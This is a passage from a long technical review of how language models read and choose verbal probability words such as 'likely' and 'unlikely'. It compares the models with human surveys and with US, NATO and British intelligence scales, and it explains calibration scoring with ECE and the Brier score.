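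A gap between GPT-4 and the median person also does not mean that GPT-4 misreads the word, because people disagree with each other. Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, had GPT-4 and 50 people from a New York University subject pool put numbers on 23 phrases. Half of the people imagined a doctor talking about a drug's side effects, and half a financial consultant talking about investments. GPT-4 did both. If $p_{ik}$ is participant $i$'s number for phrase $k$, that participant's disagreement with everyone else is

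$$D_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{23} (p_{ik} - p_{jk})^2}$$

GPT-4 scored lower than the median participant in both settings, so it agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another. This is easier than it sounds, because anyone whose answers are near the middle of the group gets a low score, and most individuals have a few unusual answers that raise theirs. The measure can also hide a small but consistent error in one direction. Maloney and colleagues found such an error in GPT-4, which spread its numbers out more than people did. Where its estimates for two phrases differed by 10 points, the median participant's typically differed by about 8.

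GPT-4 also occasionally gave an erratic answer. It once put "not certain" at 95%, reasoning that something can be highly probable without being certain. The answer did not recur in four repeats of the test. A one-off error like this would be hard to catch in a summary of a hundred reports.

### Pronouns and Chinese

Tang and colleagues also tested sentences about "he" or "she". The models' answers varied less, and for some expressions, including "highly likely" and "improbable", every sentence got the same number. Kejriwal says the estimates became more rigid when a prompt changed from "he" to "she", but the preprint found almost no difference between the two pronouns. Ballon attributes the effect to the presence of either gendered pronoun.

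Even that is doubtful, because the preprint's gendered and neutral sentences differed in topic as well as pronoun. The ten gendered sentences all described personal habits, such as taking the bus to work or baking a cake for birthdays, while the fifteen neutral ones ranged from film festivals to military airfields. Sentences about habits would probably get more uniform answers than sentences about unrelated things, whatever pronoun they contained.

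Translating the neutral sentences into Chinese changed some answers substantially. GPT-4's median shifted by 10 points for "highly likely" and by 40 for "we doubt", and GPT-3.5's shifted by 65 for "we doubt". The large shifts for "we doubt" may come from the translation, since the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect that something is true". ERNIE 4.0, which Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text, differed significantly from the survey respondents on 12 of the 17 expressions. But the respondents judged the English expressions, so without a Chinese survey it is unclear whether the models misread the Chinese terms or read them as Chinese speakers do.

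OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023 and has replaced both several times since, so the 15-point gap for "likely" may not hold for newer models.

### Nineteen models and eleven words

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) tested 19 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave each model 11 expressions, one at a time and without surrounding sentences, and asked it to estimate, from 0 to 100, how probable an event was if the expression described it. They asked ten times per expression and compared the averages with a synthesis of 20 studies of human readers that the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz published in 1990.

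On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. They also gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly the same numbers as people do, but the prompt had nearly supplied these answers by defining 0 as definitely not happening, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as definitely happening.

For the other words, the models tended to give higher numbers than people did. The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word, as do people. Some people take it to mean almost no chance and others a nearly even chance, so the 37% average may not describe what either group of people thinks.

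Petridis and colleagues also added up the numbers for opposites. If $\mu(w)$ is the average number for a word and $\mu(\bar{w})$ is the average for its opposite, then

$$D(w, \bar{w}) = \mu(w) + \mu(\bar{w}) - 100$$

If "likely" gets 70 and "unlikely" gets 30, $D$ is zero. A negative $D$ means that the two numbers add up to less than 100. The last column below subtracts people's $D$ from the models' $D$ to show how much higher the models' numbers are for the two words combined.

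| Pair | $D$ for models | $D$ for people | Combined upward shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible, certain | −0.07 | −2 | about 2 points |
| Very unlikely, very likely | −4.26 | −7 | about 3 points |
| Improbable, probable | −8.75 | −16 | about 7 points |
| Unlikely, likely | −4.29 | −15 | about 11 points |

These sums show how much an analyst's choice of wording can matter. "The brigades will likely move" and "the brigades are unlikely to stay" describe the same event, but people infer a chance of movement 15 points higher from the second sentence, because they read "unlikely" as a stronger word than "likely". For the average model, the difference is about 4 points. In this respect the models are more consistent than people, and closer to the US scale, where the bands for "likely" and "unlikely" mirror each other exactly.

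The sums also show that the upward shift is mostly in the middle of the scale. Together, "likely" and "unlikely" rose by about 11 points, while "very likely" and "very unlikely" rose by only about 3. Petridis and colleagues also checked whether negative words had risen more than positive ones. The difference, which they call suggestive, averaged 2.1 points. It was borderline significant, and was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers.

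If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its readers do, a patient who reads that side effects are unlikely will underestimate the risk. This follows only if the model uses the word for the same probability it gives when interpreting it. The researchers examined this in a separate test that went from numbers to words and back.

Asking for a short explanation along with the number made most models more consistent from one trial to the next. It did not remove the upward shift, and it increased the differences between models. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, sometimes put "impossible" at 50% because it had no context, and once put it at 90%. When asked about "almost certain", another small model, gpt-oss-20b, instead considered how often anyone would type the exact text of the prompt, and answered 1%. Averages over 19 models hide such failures,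 but an agency would use one model, perhaps a small one that runs on its own computers.

The study used only one wording for each type of question, so a different prompt might shift the numbers. Leaving out the sentences isolates the meaning of the word, but analysts always use these words about something, and a model may already assign a probability to it.

### When the model disagrees with the speaker

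Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether such views affect the number. They used sentences in which a named person is unsure about something, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets," and asked how probable the statement was from Maria's perspective. Readers can't check a claim about an unknown woman's boss, so they must rely almost entirely on the word "likely."

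The researchers put 14 expressions into 60 uncheckable statements of this kind. They collected answers from 94 people in the United States and from ten models, and scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same number for that expression. Someone who always gave the most common answer would average 27.6%. People averaged 17.6%, and seven of the ten models scored higher than that, including GPT-4 at 24.4% and Google's Gemini at 25.4%.

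Typical answers also score well on this measure, and the models gave almost no others. For a given expression, the middle half of people's answers spanned 15 points on average, while GPT-4's spanned about one point. An agency that tested its wording on GPT-4 would have learned roughly what the typical reader understands, but not how many readers understand something different.

Belem and colleagues then used statements whose truth the models could judge, such as "the nearest planet to the sun is Mercury" and the same sentence with Mars. Maria's belief should get the same number in both cases, because the probability word is the same. Yet the six best models' answers averaged 7.0 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the difference reached 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. With 400 more statements from school science questions, the difference ranged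 from about 6 to 17 points for every model but one.

A test with headlines shows how this can distort a summary. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages with almost the same structure. Scientists thought it "probable" in one that human activities are the main driver of climate change, and in the other that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. ChatGPT wrote in its first headline that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main driver, and in its second that a study "suggests" a "possible" link. ChatGPT was right to doubt the claim about vaccines, but neither headline accurately reports how sure the scientists in the passage were.

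The same thing could happen to an intelligence judgment. Suppose a human source reports that State A has ordered two brigades to the border, and an analyst writes that State A will likely move them. A second model records the analyst's probability in a table. If State A has never done anything like this in the model's training text, the model might record 55% where it would otherwise have recorded 70%. The analyst's new evidence would then lose weight because it contradicts what people already believed, which is when a report is most valuable. A reader of the table would see the lower number under the analyst's name and couldn't tell that the model had contributed to it. If the reader then asked the same model for its own forecast, the two numbers would look like independent opinions that agreed.

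A reader who is making a forecast should combine a speaker's claim with background knowledge, but one who is reporting what an analyst thinks has to keep the two apart. This distinction affects how to interpret the results of Tang and colleagues, who asked the model for its own probability that each statement was true. GPT-4 could reasonably have used background information about museums when judging a statement that one "likely" gets crowded on weekends. Some of its 15-point gap for "likely" may therefore reflect its estimates of how probable the events were, not its interpretation of the word.

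It is unclear how large the effect would be in intelligence work. The experiment used simple factual statements that the models nearly always knew to be true or false, while a model can have only a weak opinion about whether two brigades will move next month. A weaker opinion should distort the number less. The models also date from the first half of 2024 or earlier, and the 2026 test of 19 models could not detect the problem because it used probability words without statements.

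### The models' numbers on the American scale

None of these comparisons used an official scale as the standard, but the sums for opposite words allow a rough comparison with one. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier surveys of human readers and puts "unlikely" at 19.8%, "probable" at 68.2% and "very likely" at 85.3%. The models in the 2026 test tended to give higher numbers than people for both words in a pair, so the excess for either word should be no more than the combined excess for the pair. For "unlikely", this gives a range of about 20–31%. "Likely" and "unlikely" add up to 95.7% for the average model, so "likely" must be about 65–76%. The table applies the same reasoning to the other pairs. The ranges could be off by a few points because the pooled surveys are not identical to the 1990 synthesis that the models were compared with.

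| Term | US band | Average of the 19 models | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 8–10% (estimate) | inside |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 20–31% (estimate) | inside, toward the bottom |
| Improbable | 20–45% | 16–23% (estimate) | at or below the bottom edge |
| Even chance | 45–55% | about 50% | inside |
| Possible | no band | about 51% | not on the scale |
| Probable | 55–80% | 68–75% (estimate) | inside |
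| Likely | 55–80% | 65–76% (estimate) | inside |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 85–88% (estimate) | inside |

Only "improbable" is at risk of falling outside its band. The older GPT-4 put "likely" at about 80%, on the border with "very likely", and "highly likely" at 90%, inside the band for "very likely". GPT-4's median for "almost certain" matched that of the survey respondents, but this doesn't guarantee that it falls within the official band, since several groups of analysts have read the term as less than the official 95%. These figures are also averages. Some models were much further from the human numbers than others, and two small ones, Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B, deviated the most.

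"Possible", "impossible" and "certain" have no probability band. This matters most for "possible", because analysts use it often. Kent wanted the word kept for odds that nobody can estimate. If an analyst uses it that way and a model records 51%, a reader of the resulting table would think that somebody had weighed the evidence and found the chances roughly even, when the analyst meant that nobody could tell.

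A model whose numbers fit the US scale can still misread an ally's report. The estimate of 85–88% for "very likely" is too low for NATO's scale, where the term means a chance above 90%. GPT-4's 80% for "likely" fits NATO's band of 60–90% but exceeds the British band, which ends at about 75%. Because the scales conflict, no fixed set of numbers learned in training can fit all three, and the model has to know which scale the writer was using.

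### Putting the scale in the prompt

The obvious remedy is to include the right table in the prompt. No published study appears to have done this with an official scale and measured how often a model's interpretations stayed inside the bands. The former US analyst who gave ChatGPT a four-band scale asked it only one question, which called for a word rather than a number.

There is some indirect evidence that defining the terms in the prompt would work. The 19 models placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost perfectly, and these were the three expressions whose values Petridis and colleagues had spelled out in the prompt. But these terms are easy, because the definitions agree with what the words already mean. A good test would use terms whose official meanings are surprising, such as "remote chance", which analysts read as far more than the official 1–5%. Researchers could also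 swap the British table for NATO's and see whether the number for "highly likely" rises above 90%. If it stayed the same, the model would be using its usual value for the phrase instead of the table's.

Most of Mandel and Irwin's participants who were given only a probability word chose a number outside that word's range on NATO's scale, even though they had just seen the scale. A model with the scale in its prompt does not have to remember it, so it could well do better than they did.

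Even perfect compliance would help only if the analyst had followed the scale too, and the same former analyst recalls that few did.

### Students, the public and analysts

None of the human benchmarks in these studies were designed for intelligence work. Tang and colleagues' 123 respondents were undergraduates, which they list as a key limitation. Maloney and colleagues used a university subject pool, Belem and colleagues recruited members of the public online, and the 1990 synthesis combines studies of many different groups. An intelligence officer could object that this doesn't matter, because analysts have an official scale and a model that reads their reports should follow it even if students would not.

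The objection is right in principle, and it changes some of the results. The 19 models gave "unlikely" a higher number than the pooled human benchmark of 19.8%, but that benchmark is just below the US band, so the higher number brings the models closer to the official meaning. It also brings them closer to Canadian, British and Dutch participants from the intelligence world, who put "unlikely" at 28–31%, near the top of the models' estimated range. The large gap for "possible" also depends on the benchmark. Wark's analysts most often put that word at 50%, almost the same as the models' 51%, although that figure is hard to interpret.

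GPT-4's 80% for "likely" is harder to justify. Four groups of analysts have put the word at 69–74%, so GPT-4's number is too high by their standard too, though by less than it is by the students'. The effect of a model's beliefs does not depend on the benchmark, because Belem and colleagues found it by comparing each model's answers for true statements with its answers for false ones. No official scale gives "likely" a lower probability when the reader disagrees with the statement.

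The public's understanding of these words is also the right benchmark for some purposes. Ministers, their staff and people who follow Defence Intelligence's public posts may never have looked at the official scale. When a model drafts text for such readers, how ordinary people understand "likely" matters more than how a directive defines it.

The best benchmark for a model that reads analysts' reports would be the probabilities the analysts meant. Researchers could test this with reports in which analysts wrote both a word and a number, such as those from Alan Barnes's Canadian unit. They could remove the numbers, ask a model to infer them from the text, and count how often it was right.

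## What word a model chooses for a probability

A model that drafts an estimate has to turn a probability, or evidence that implies one, into a word, which is the reverse of reading an estimate. Skill at reading these words does not guarantee skill at choosing them, so researchers test the two separately.

### Twenty heights and five phrases

Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 small samples of numbers and asked it to describe what would probably come next. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens from an unknown population. In ascending order (the prompt had them shuffled), they were:

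76, 79, 89, 89, 91, 92, 93, 94, 96, 96, 97, 98, 100, 103, 105, 108, 111, 114, 116, 117

GPT-4 had to complete a sentence about whether the next specimen's height would be below 99. It could choose "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not". Twelve of the 20 heights are below 99, which is 60%. The researchers' answer key uses "maybe" for 41% to 61%, so "maybe" is correct. On the US scale, 60% is "likely", so a model that had learned that scale would have been marked wrong.

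The full test had 360 questions about heights, scores and sounds, with various cut-offs and a choice of either five phrases or three. The researchers scored the answers in four ways:

- **Pair-wise consistency:** opposite outcomes must get opposite phrases. If "below 99" is "likely", "above 99" must be "unlikely". "Maybe" is its own opposite.
- **Monotonicity consistency:** as the cut-off falls and fewer heights qualify, the phrases must never get stronger. They may stay the same.
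- **Empirical consistency:** the phrase must match the share of the sample that qualifies, as "maybe" matches 12 out of 20.
- **Empirical monotonicity consistency:** from one cut-off to the next, the phrase must get stronger, get weaker or stay the same exactly when the correct phrase does.

The next table applies the answer key to five cut-offs. The last column shows the researchers' example of a perfectly monotonic set of answers.

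| Next height | Heights that qualify | Share | Correct phrase | Example answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 99 | 12 | 60% | maybe | almost certainly |
| Below 96 | 8 | 40% | unlikely | likely |
| Below 93 | 6 | 30% | unlikely | maybe |
| Below 89 | 2 | 10% | almost certainly not | unlikely |
| Below 80 | 2 | 10% | almost certainly not | almost certainly not |

The example answers get full marks for monotonicity because they weaken steadily, but four of the five are wrong.

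The measures can also contradict each other. Eight of the 20 heights are above 99, and the key's phrase for 40% is "unlikely". A model that counted perfectly would therefore answer "maybe" for below 99 and "unlikely" for above 99. These phrases are not opposites, so the model would fail the pair-wise measure. This happens because the key's range for "maybe" is not centered on 50%.

GPT-4 beat random guessing on all four measures but fell well short of 100% on most of them. Its monotonicity score was nearly perfect, but only because it kept choosing the same phrase as the cut-off moved. Its score dropped steeply on empirical monotonicity, which penalizes this repetition. Its phrases matched the sample more often when it had three to choose from instead of five, partly because a random guess is right a third of the time with three phrases and a fifth of the time with five.

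The researchers then told GPT-4 to compute the probability before choosing a phrase. Only empirical consistency improved significantly, and the gains were small (roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations). Working out that 12 of 20 is 60% helped GPT-4 somewhat to choose the right phrase, but did not reliably make its answers to related questions consistent with each other. The researchers used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models are much better at arithmetic. A test that supplies the probability does not require the model to do this arithmetic.

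### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues ran such a test on their 19 models. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If a model turns 72 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, its round-trip error is 3 points. The researchers drew 30 numbers, of which 26 were different, and repeated the whole trip five times for each. With $x_i$ for the starting number and $\hat{x}_i$ for the one that came back, a model's average error is

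$$\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150} |x_i - \hat{x}_i|$$

Two independent random numbers between 0 and 100 differ by 33.3 on average, but a model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25, so 33.3 is too easy a standard.

A model that only ever returns $k$ different numbers also can't get a perfect score. At best, it can divide the scale into $k$ equal parts and return the middle of the part that contains the correct value. Each part is $100/k$ wide, and a random point in it is on average a quarter of that width from the middle, so the lowest possible average error is $25/k$.

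| Model | Different numbers returned | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The last four models did worse than one that always answers 50, but not all of them answered at random. To test for this, the researchers shuffled each model's returned numbers among its starting numbers 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled pairs did at least as well as the real ones. Only Mistral 7B was clearly no better than chance, and Llama 3 8B was borderline. Qwen 14B and GPT-5.4 nano did better than the shuffled pairs, so their words carried some information about the number.

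Models with larger vocabularies did not always have smaller errors. Gemma 4 8B returned 20 different numbers, but when asked about the same number five times, it used nearly three different phrases on average. GPT-5.4 returned only nine different numbers and almost always chose the same phrase for the same number. Smaller versions of a model tended to do worse than larger ones.

An official scale loses information too, and the same reasoning shows how much. If a writer always picks the right word and the reader always assumes the middle of its band, the average error for probabilities spread evenly across a scale with bands of width $w_j$ is

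$$\frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{4\sum_j w_j}$$

This comes to about 4.7 points for the US scale and 6.0 for NATO's five bands. The best models, with no restriction on their wording, therefore preserved about as much information as two people who used the US scale perfectly.

But these models were converting their own words back into probabilities. A model that used "unlikely" for 45% and converted it back to 45% would have a round-trip error of zero, even though a person who read the word as 20% would be 25 points off.

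### Consistent and still wrong

Checking whether a model's words fit the numbers requires a standard outside the model. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil made this comparison for nine models in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026). They simulated a forecasting program whose results a language model has to explain to the public. Each forecast consisted of 100 probabilities scattered around a central value, which ranged from 5% to 95% across forecasts. The model read the figures as part of a story about floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants or the northern lights. It then chose one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

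The researchers asked each question ten times at each of ten temperatures. The temperature setting controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. Their consistency score is the share of pairs of repeated answers that agree.

They call their other score calibration, but it compares words with the numbers in the prompt, not with what later happened. "Ordering score" describes it better. For likelihood, it takes every pair of forecasts that got different phrases and checks whether the stronger phrase went to the higher central value. A tie counts as half. The score then goes down if the model left some of the phrases unused. If $R$ is the share of pairs in the right order and $k$ is the number of phrases the model used, then

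$$\text{ordering score} = R \times \frac{\log k}{\log 7}$$

| Model | Likelihood: consistency | Likelihood: ordering | Uncertainty: consistency | Uncertainty: ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
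| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

DeepSeek-R1 7B almost always gave the same answer to the same likelihood question, but its answers had little to do with the numbers. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a model that called every forecast "likely" would be perfectly consistent and have an ordering score of zero. A model that used only two phrases, without regard to the numbers, would have half its pairs in the right order and score about 0.18. DeepSeek-R1 had the same score, although other faults could also produce it.

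An office can check a model's consistency without knowing the right answer, for example by running a draft ten times and seeing whether "likely" appears every time. This would catch a model that picks words at random, but not one that consistently uses the wrong word.

GPT-5.4 was the exception for likelihood. It used one phrase for each central value and moved up the list step by step as the value rose, whatever the story was about. Compared with a reference scale drawn from expert sources and the IPCC, its phrases were off by 8 points on average, while the other models' errors ranged from 24 to 41 points.

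All nine models tended to choose phrases that were too strong for the number. Petridis and colleagues had expected phrases that were too weak, because models attach high numbers to probability words. The reference scale may explain part of this conflict, since a phrase that is too strong by the IPCC's strict definitions can sound right to the public. GPT-5.4's bias was only about 1 point, which is too small to matter much.

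No model scored higher when it was told the central value instead of having to work it out from 100 figures. The researchers conclude that the difficulty is in choosing the word, not in the arithmetic. Raising the temperature slightly improved the ordering scores, probably because the models then used more of the list, but it made the answers much less consistent.

No model scored above 0.40 for the uncertainty phrases, and most kept to "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". The low scores are partly due to the scoring method, which penalized models for not using "completely uncertain". Even in the least certain forecasts, the 100 figures typically lay within about 7 points of the center, so that phrase would have been a strange description of any of them. Scoring the phrases by how widely the figures were actually spread raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.37 to 0.57.

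### Whether a model acts on the odds it is told

Analysts can also learn something about a model's probabilities from what it writes when it does not hedge. If a model accepts that the chance of a troop movement is 70%, one might expect the troops to move in about 70 of 100 scenarios it drafts.

In one prompt from *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and takes one out, and the model has to supply the color. The chance of red is 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave "red" a token probability of 99.7%.

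The researchers scored 12 models on many prompts of this kind by the distance between their token probabilities and the correct ones, where 0 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.40, and a rule that always gives the more common color 100% scored 0.47. Assigning the probabilities at random scored 0.27, better than any of the models. A rule that always gives the more common color 70% scored 0.15.

GPT-4o arguably did nothing wrong by choosing red, but the same argument does not cover GPT-4o mini's results. The sentence needs one color, red is slightly more likely, and a person who had to bet would also say red every time. The researchers acknowledge that they are assuming what a model ought to do. However, when purple came before white in the prompt, GPT-4o mini put nearly all the probability on purple even if the bag held more white marbles. When white came first, it picked the more common color 99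 times out of 100. A betting strategy would not explain this difference, because the order in which the colors are mentioned does not change the odds.

Newer models have not clearly improved. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), an update from the same research group, reports that GPT-5.2 always favored the more common color, while GPT-4.1 mini almost always favored the first one mentioned. The researchers had to switch off GPT-5.2's step-by-step reasoning to see its token probabilities, so its result may not hold in normal use.

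Models can state the odds correctly, though, even when their answers don't follow them. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, about half of GPT-4o's answers would have had to change to match the instructions, compared with 3% for the distributions it described.

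Post-training seems to make this worse. For OLMo 2, whose developers have published every stage of its training, the share of answers that would have to change rose from 24% after pre-training to 44% at the end of post-training. This makes sense if post-training rewards the best single answer, since always giving an answer that is right 70% of the time gets more reward than giving a mixture of answers.

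An analyst who wants a model's probability should therefore ask for it instead of counting scenarios. The brigades might move in all 100 drafts even if the model's stated probability would be 70%. The finding also casts some doubt on measuring a model's internal uncertainty by how often its repeated answers conflict, because the answers may agree more than the model's own description of the odds would justify. It doesn't invalidate the method, because Jang and colleagues gave the model explicit odds to imitate, while researchers using the method usually ask factual questions, on which models do contradict themselves.

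### One judgment from the model to the reader

Suppose GPT-5 drafts the brigade estimate 100 times and predicts in 60 of the drafts that State A will move its brigades. If we take that count at face value, the model's internal probability of a move is 60%. An officer then reads one draft, which says that State A will "likely" move its brigades. The judgment can change when the model picks the word and again when the officer interprets it.

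In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) measured the first step for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, and estimated the confidence behind each sentence by counting how many repeated answers did not contradict it. For each hedge, they averaged the confidence behind the sentences that contained it. They used these averages to predict the confidence behind new sentences.

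This test is generous because it allows for each model using words in its own way. If GPT-5 always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, the predictions would be excellent, even if that usage seemed odd to a reader. The predictions for GPT-5 were off by an average of 11 points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on a different set. Someone who had learned what GPT-5's "likely" means from its answers to science questions could therefore easily read the brigade estimate as a 34% or an 86% judgment.

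Other models had errors of 12 to 29 points on unfamiliar questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error, but its average confidence hardly differed from one hedge to another, so the small error does not make its words more informative. Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of this agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation for Qwen3 32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

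The second step depends on how the officer reads the word. The table below assumes that the model has chosen the correct word from the US scale. An officer who shares that scale takes the middle of the word's band, while one who doesn't reads the word as the groups of analysts in the earlier surveys typically did. The first and last rows add two other judgments for comparison.

| Inside the model | Word | Heard with a shared scale | Points lost | Heard without one | Points lost |
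|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | remote chance | 3% | 0 | 17–30% | 14–27 |
| 60% | likely | 67.5% | 7.5 | 69–74% | 9–14 |
| 85% | very likely | 87.5% | 2.5 | 83–90% | 0–5 |

The shared scale reduces the error for the brigades by only a few percentage points, because the middle of the band for "likely" is close to the analysts' reading. It makes almost no difference for "very likely". It matters most for the small risk, which a reader without the scale would take to be at least five times as large as the model meant. These are typical readings, and an individual officer could be much further off.

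If the officer instead uses the middle of NATO's band for "likely", which is 75%, the probability rises by 15 percentage points, more than it would without any scale.

A shared scale also cannot correct a model's poor choice of word. Every model that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested, except GPT-5.4, chose phrases at least 24 points off on average. If such a model calls the 60% judgment "very likely", an officer who follows the US scale will take it to mean 87.5%.

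This first loss may be the easier one to reduce. None of these experiments gave the models a table of what percentages the phrases stood for, so they show how models use the words by default, not how well they can follow a table. A model that can state 60% should be able to find the matching row easily. It could also print the number beside the word so the officer would not have to guess.

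## What calibration means and how to score it when the judgment is a word

A model can choose the right word for its 60% estimates and still be wrong about how often those events happen. Checking this requires a record of many judgments and their outcomes. Suppose a model called 100 events "very likely", and 70 of them happened. It called another 100 "unlikely", and 20 of them happened.

The usual scoring methods come from fields where forecasters give numbers, so the office first has to turn each word into a number. The simplest choice is the midpoint of the word's band on the US scale, which is 87.5% for "very likely" and 32.5% for "unlikely".

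### Calibration and discrimination

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, write calibration as an equation. With $S$ for the stated probability, and $Y$ equal to 1 if the judgment proves true and 0 if it does not, the average of $Y$ among judgments with the same $S$ must equal $S$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S] = S$$

The model in the example misses this standard with both words. Events it called "very likely" happened 17.5 points less often than the midpoint implies, and events it called "unlikely" happened 12.5 points less often. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by how often the model used each word:

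$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k w_k \, |p_k - q_k|$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of judgments that used word $k$, $p_k$ is the number assigned to the word, and $q_k$ is the share of those judgments that proved true. The model's ECE is 0.5 × 0.175 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

When forecasters give numbers, the scorer has to group similar forecasts into bins, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors within a bin can cancel. Forecasts given in words are already grouped by word, but errors can cancel within those groups too. The 70 hits for "very likely" could have come from 50 events that were certain to happen and 50 that had a 40% chance, and the office would see only the average.

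ECE also doesn't measure discrimination. Since 90 of the 200 events happened, a writer who gave every event a 45% chance would have an ECE of zero. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) warns about this strategy, which doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The model had a higher ECE, but events it called "very likely" happened three and a half times as often as events it called "unlikely".

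One way to measure discrimination is to pair every event that happened with every event that did not, and count how often the one that happened got the stronger word. Ties count as half. The result, known as the area under the curve, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The example has 90 × 110 = 9,900 pairs, of which 5,600 are in the right order and 3,700 are ties, so the area is 0.75. This measure suits words because it uses only their order, so nobody has to assign a number to "very likely".

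### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. If $f_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

A "very likely" event adds 0.0156 to the sum if it happens and 0.7656 if it doesn't. An "unlikely" event adds 0.4556 if it happens and 0.1056 if it doesn't. The average over all 200 judgments is 0.208. Perfect foresight would score 0, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

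This score rewards honesty. If an analyst believes that an event has probability $q$ but states $p$, the penalty to expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The analyst cannot change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when $p = q$. Exaggerating or hedging therefore makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper.

The same algebra, applied to each word in turn, splits the Brier score into parts. In that case $q_k$ is the share of word $k$'s judgments that proved true, and the score becomes

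$$B = \sum_k w_k \left[(p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)\right]$$

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) splits the second term in the brackets in two, which gives the standard form:

$$B = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

The table defines each part, with $\bar{y}$ for the share of all the events that happened, and works it out for the 200 judgments.

| Part | What it measures | Formula | Calculation | Value |
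|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Calibration error (lower is better) | $\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$ | 0.5 × 0.175² + 0.5 × 0.125² | 0.023 |
| Resolution | Discrimination (higher is better) | $\sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar{y})^2$ | 0.5 × 0.25² + 0.5 × 0.25² | 0.0625 |
| Uncertainty | How mixed the outcomes were | $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ | 0.45 × 0.55 | 0.2475 |

The parts give 0.023 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.208, as before. Despite the name, a lower "reliability" value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen, so two writers who judged different events cannot fairly compare their raw Brier scores. Dividing resolution by uncertainty makes the comparison somewhat fairer. For the model, this ratio is 25%, the share of the variation in outcomes that its words account for.

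The split also shows which errors the office can repair. If readers learned to take the model's "very likely" as 70% and its "unlikely" as 20%, the reliability term would drop to zero and the score would fall to 0.185. However readers change the numbers, the model will be no better at distinguishing the 70 "very likely" events that happened from the 30 that did not.

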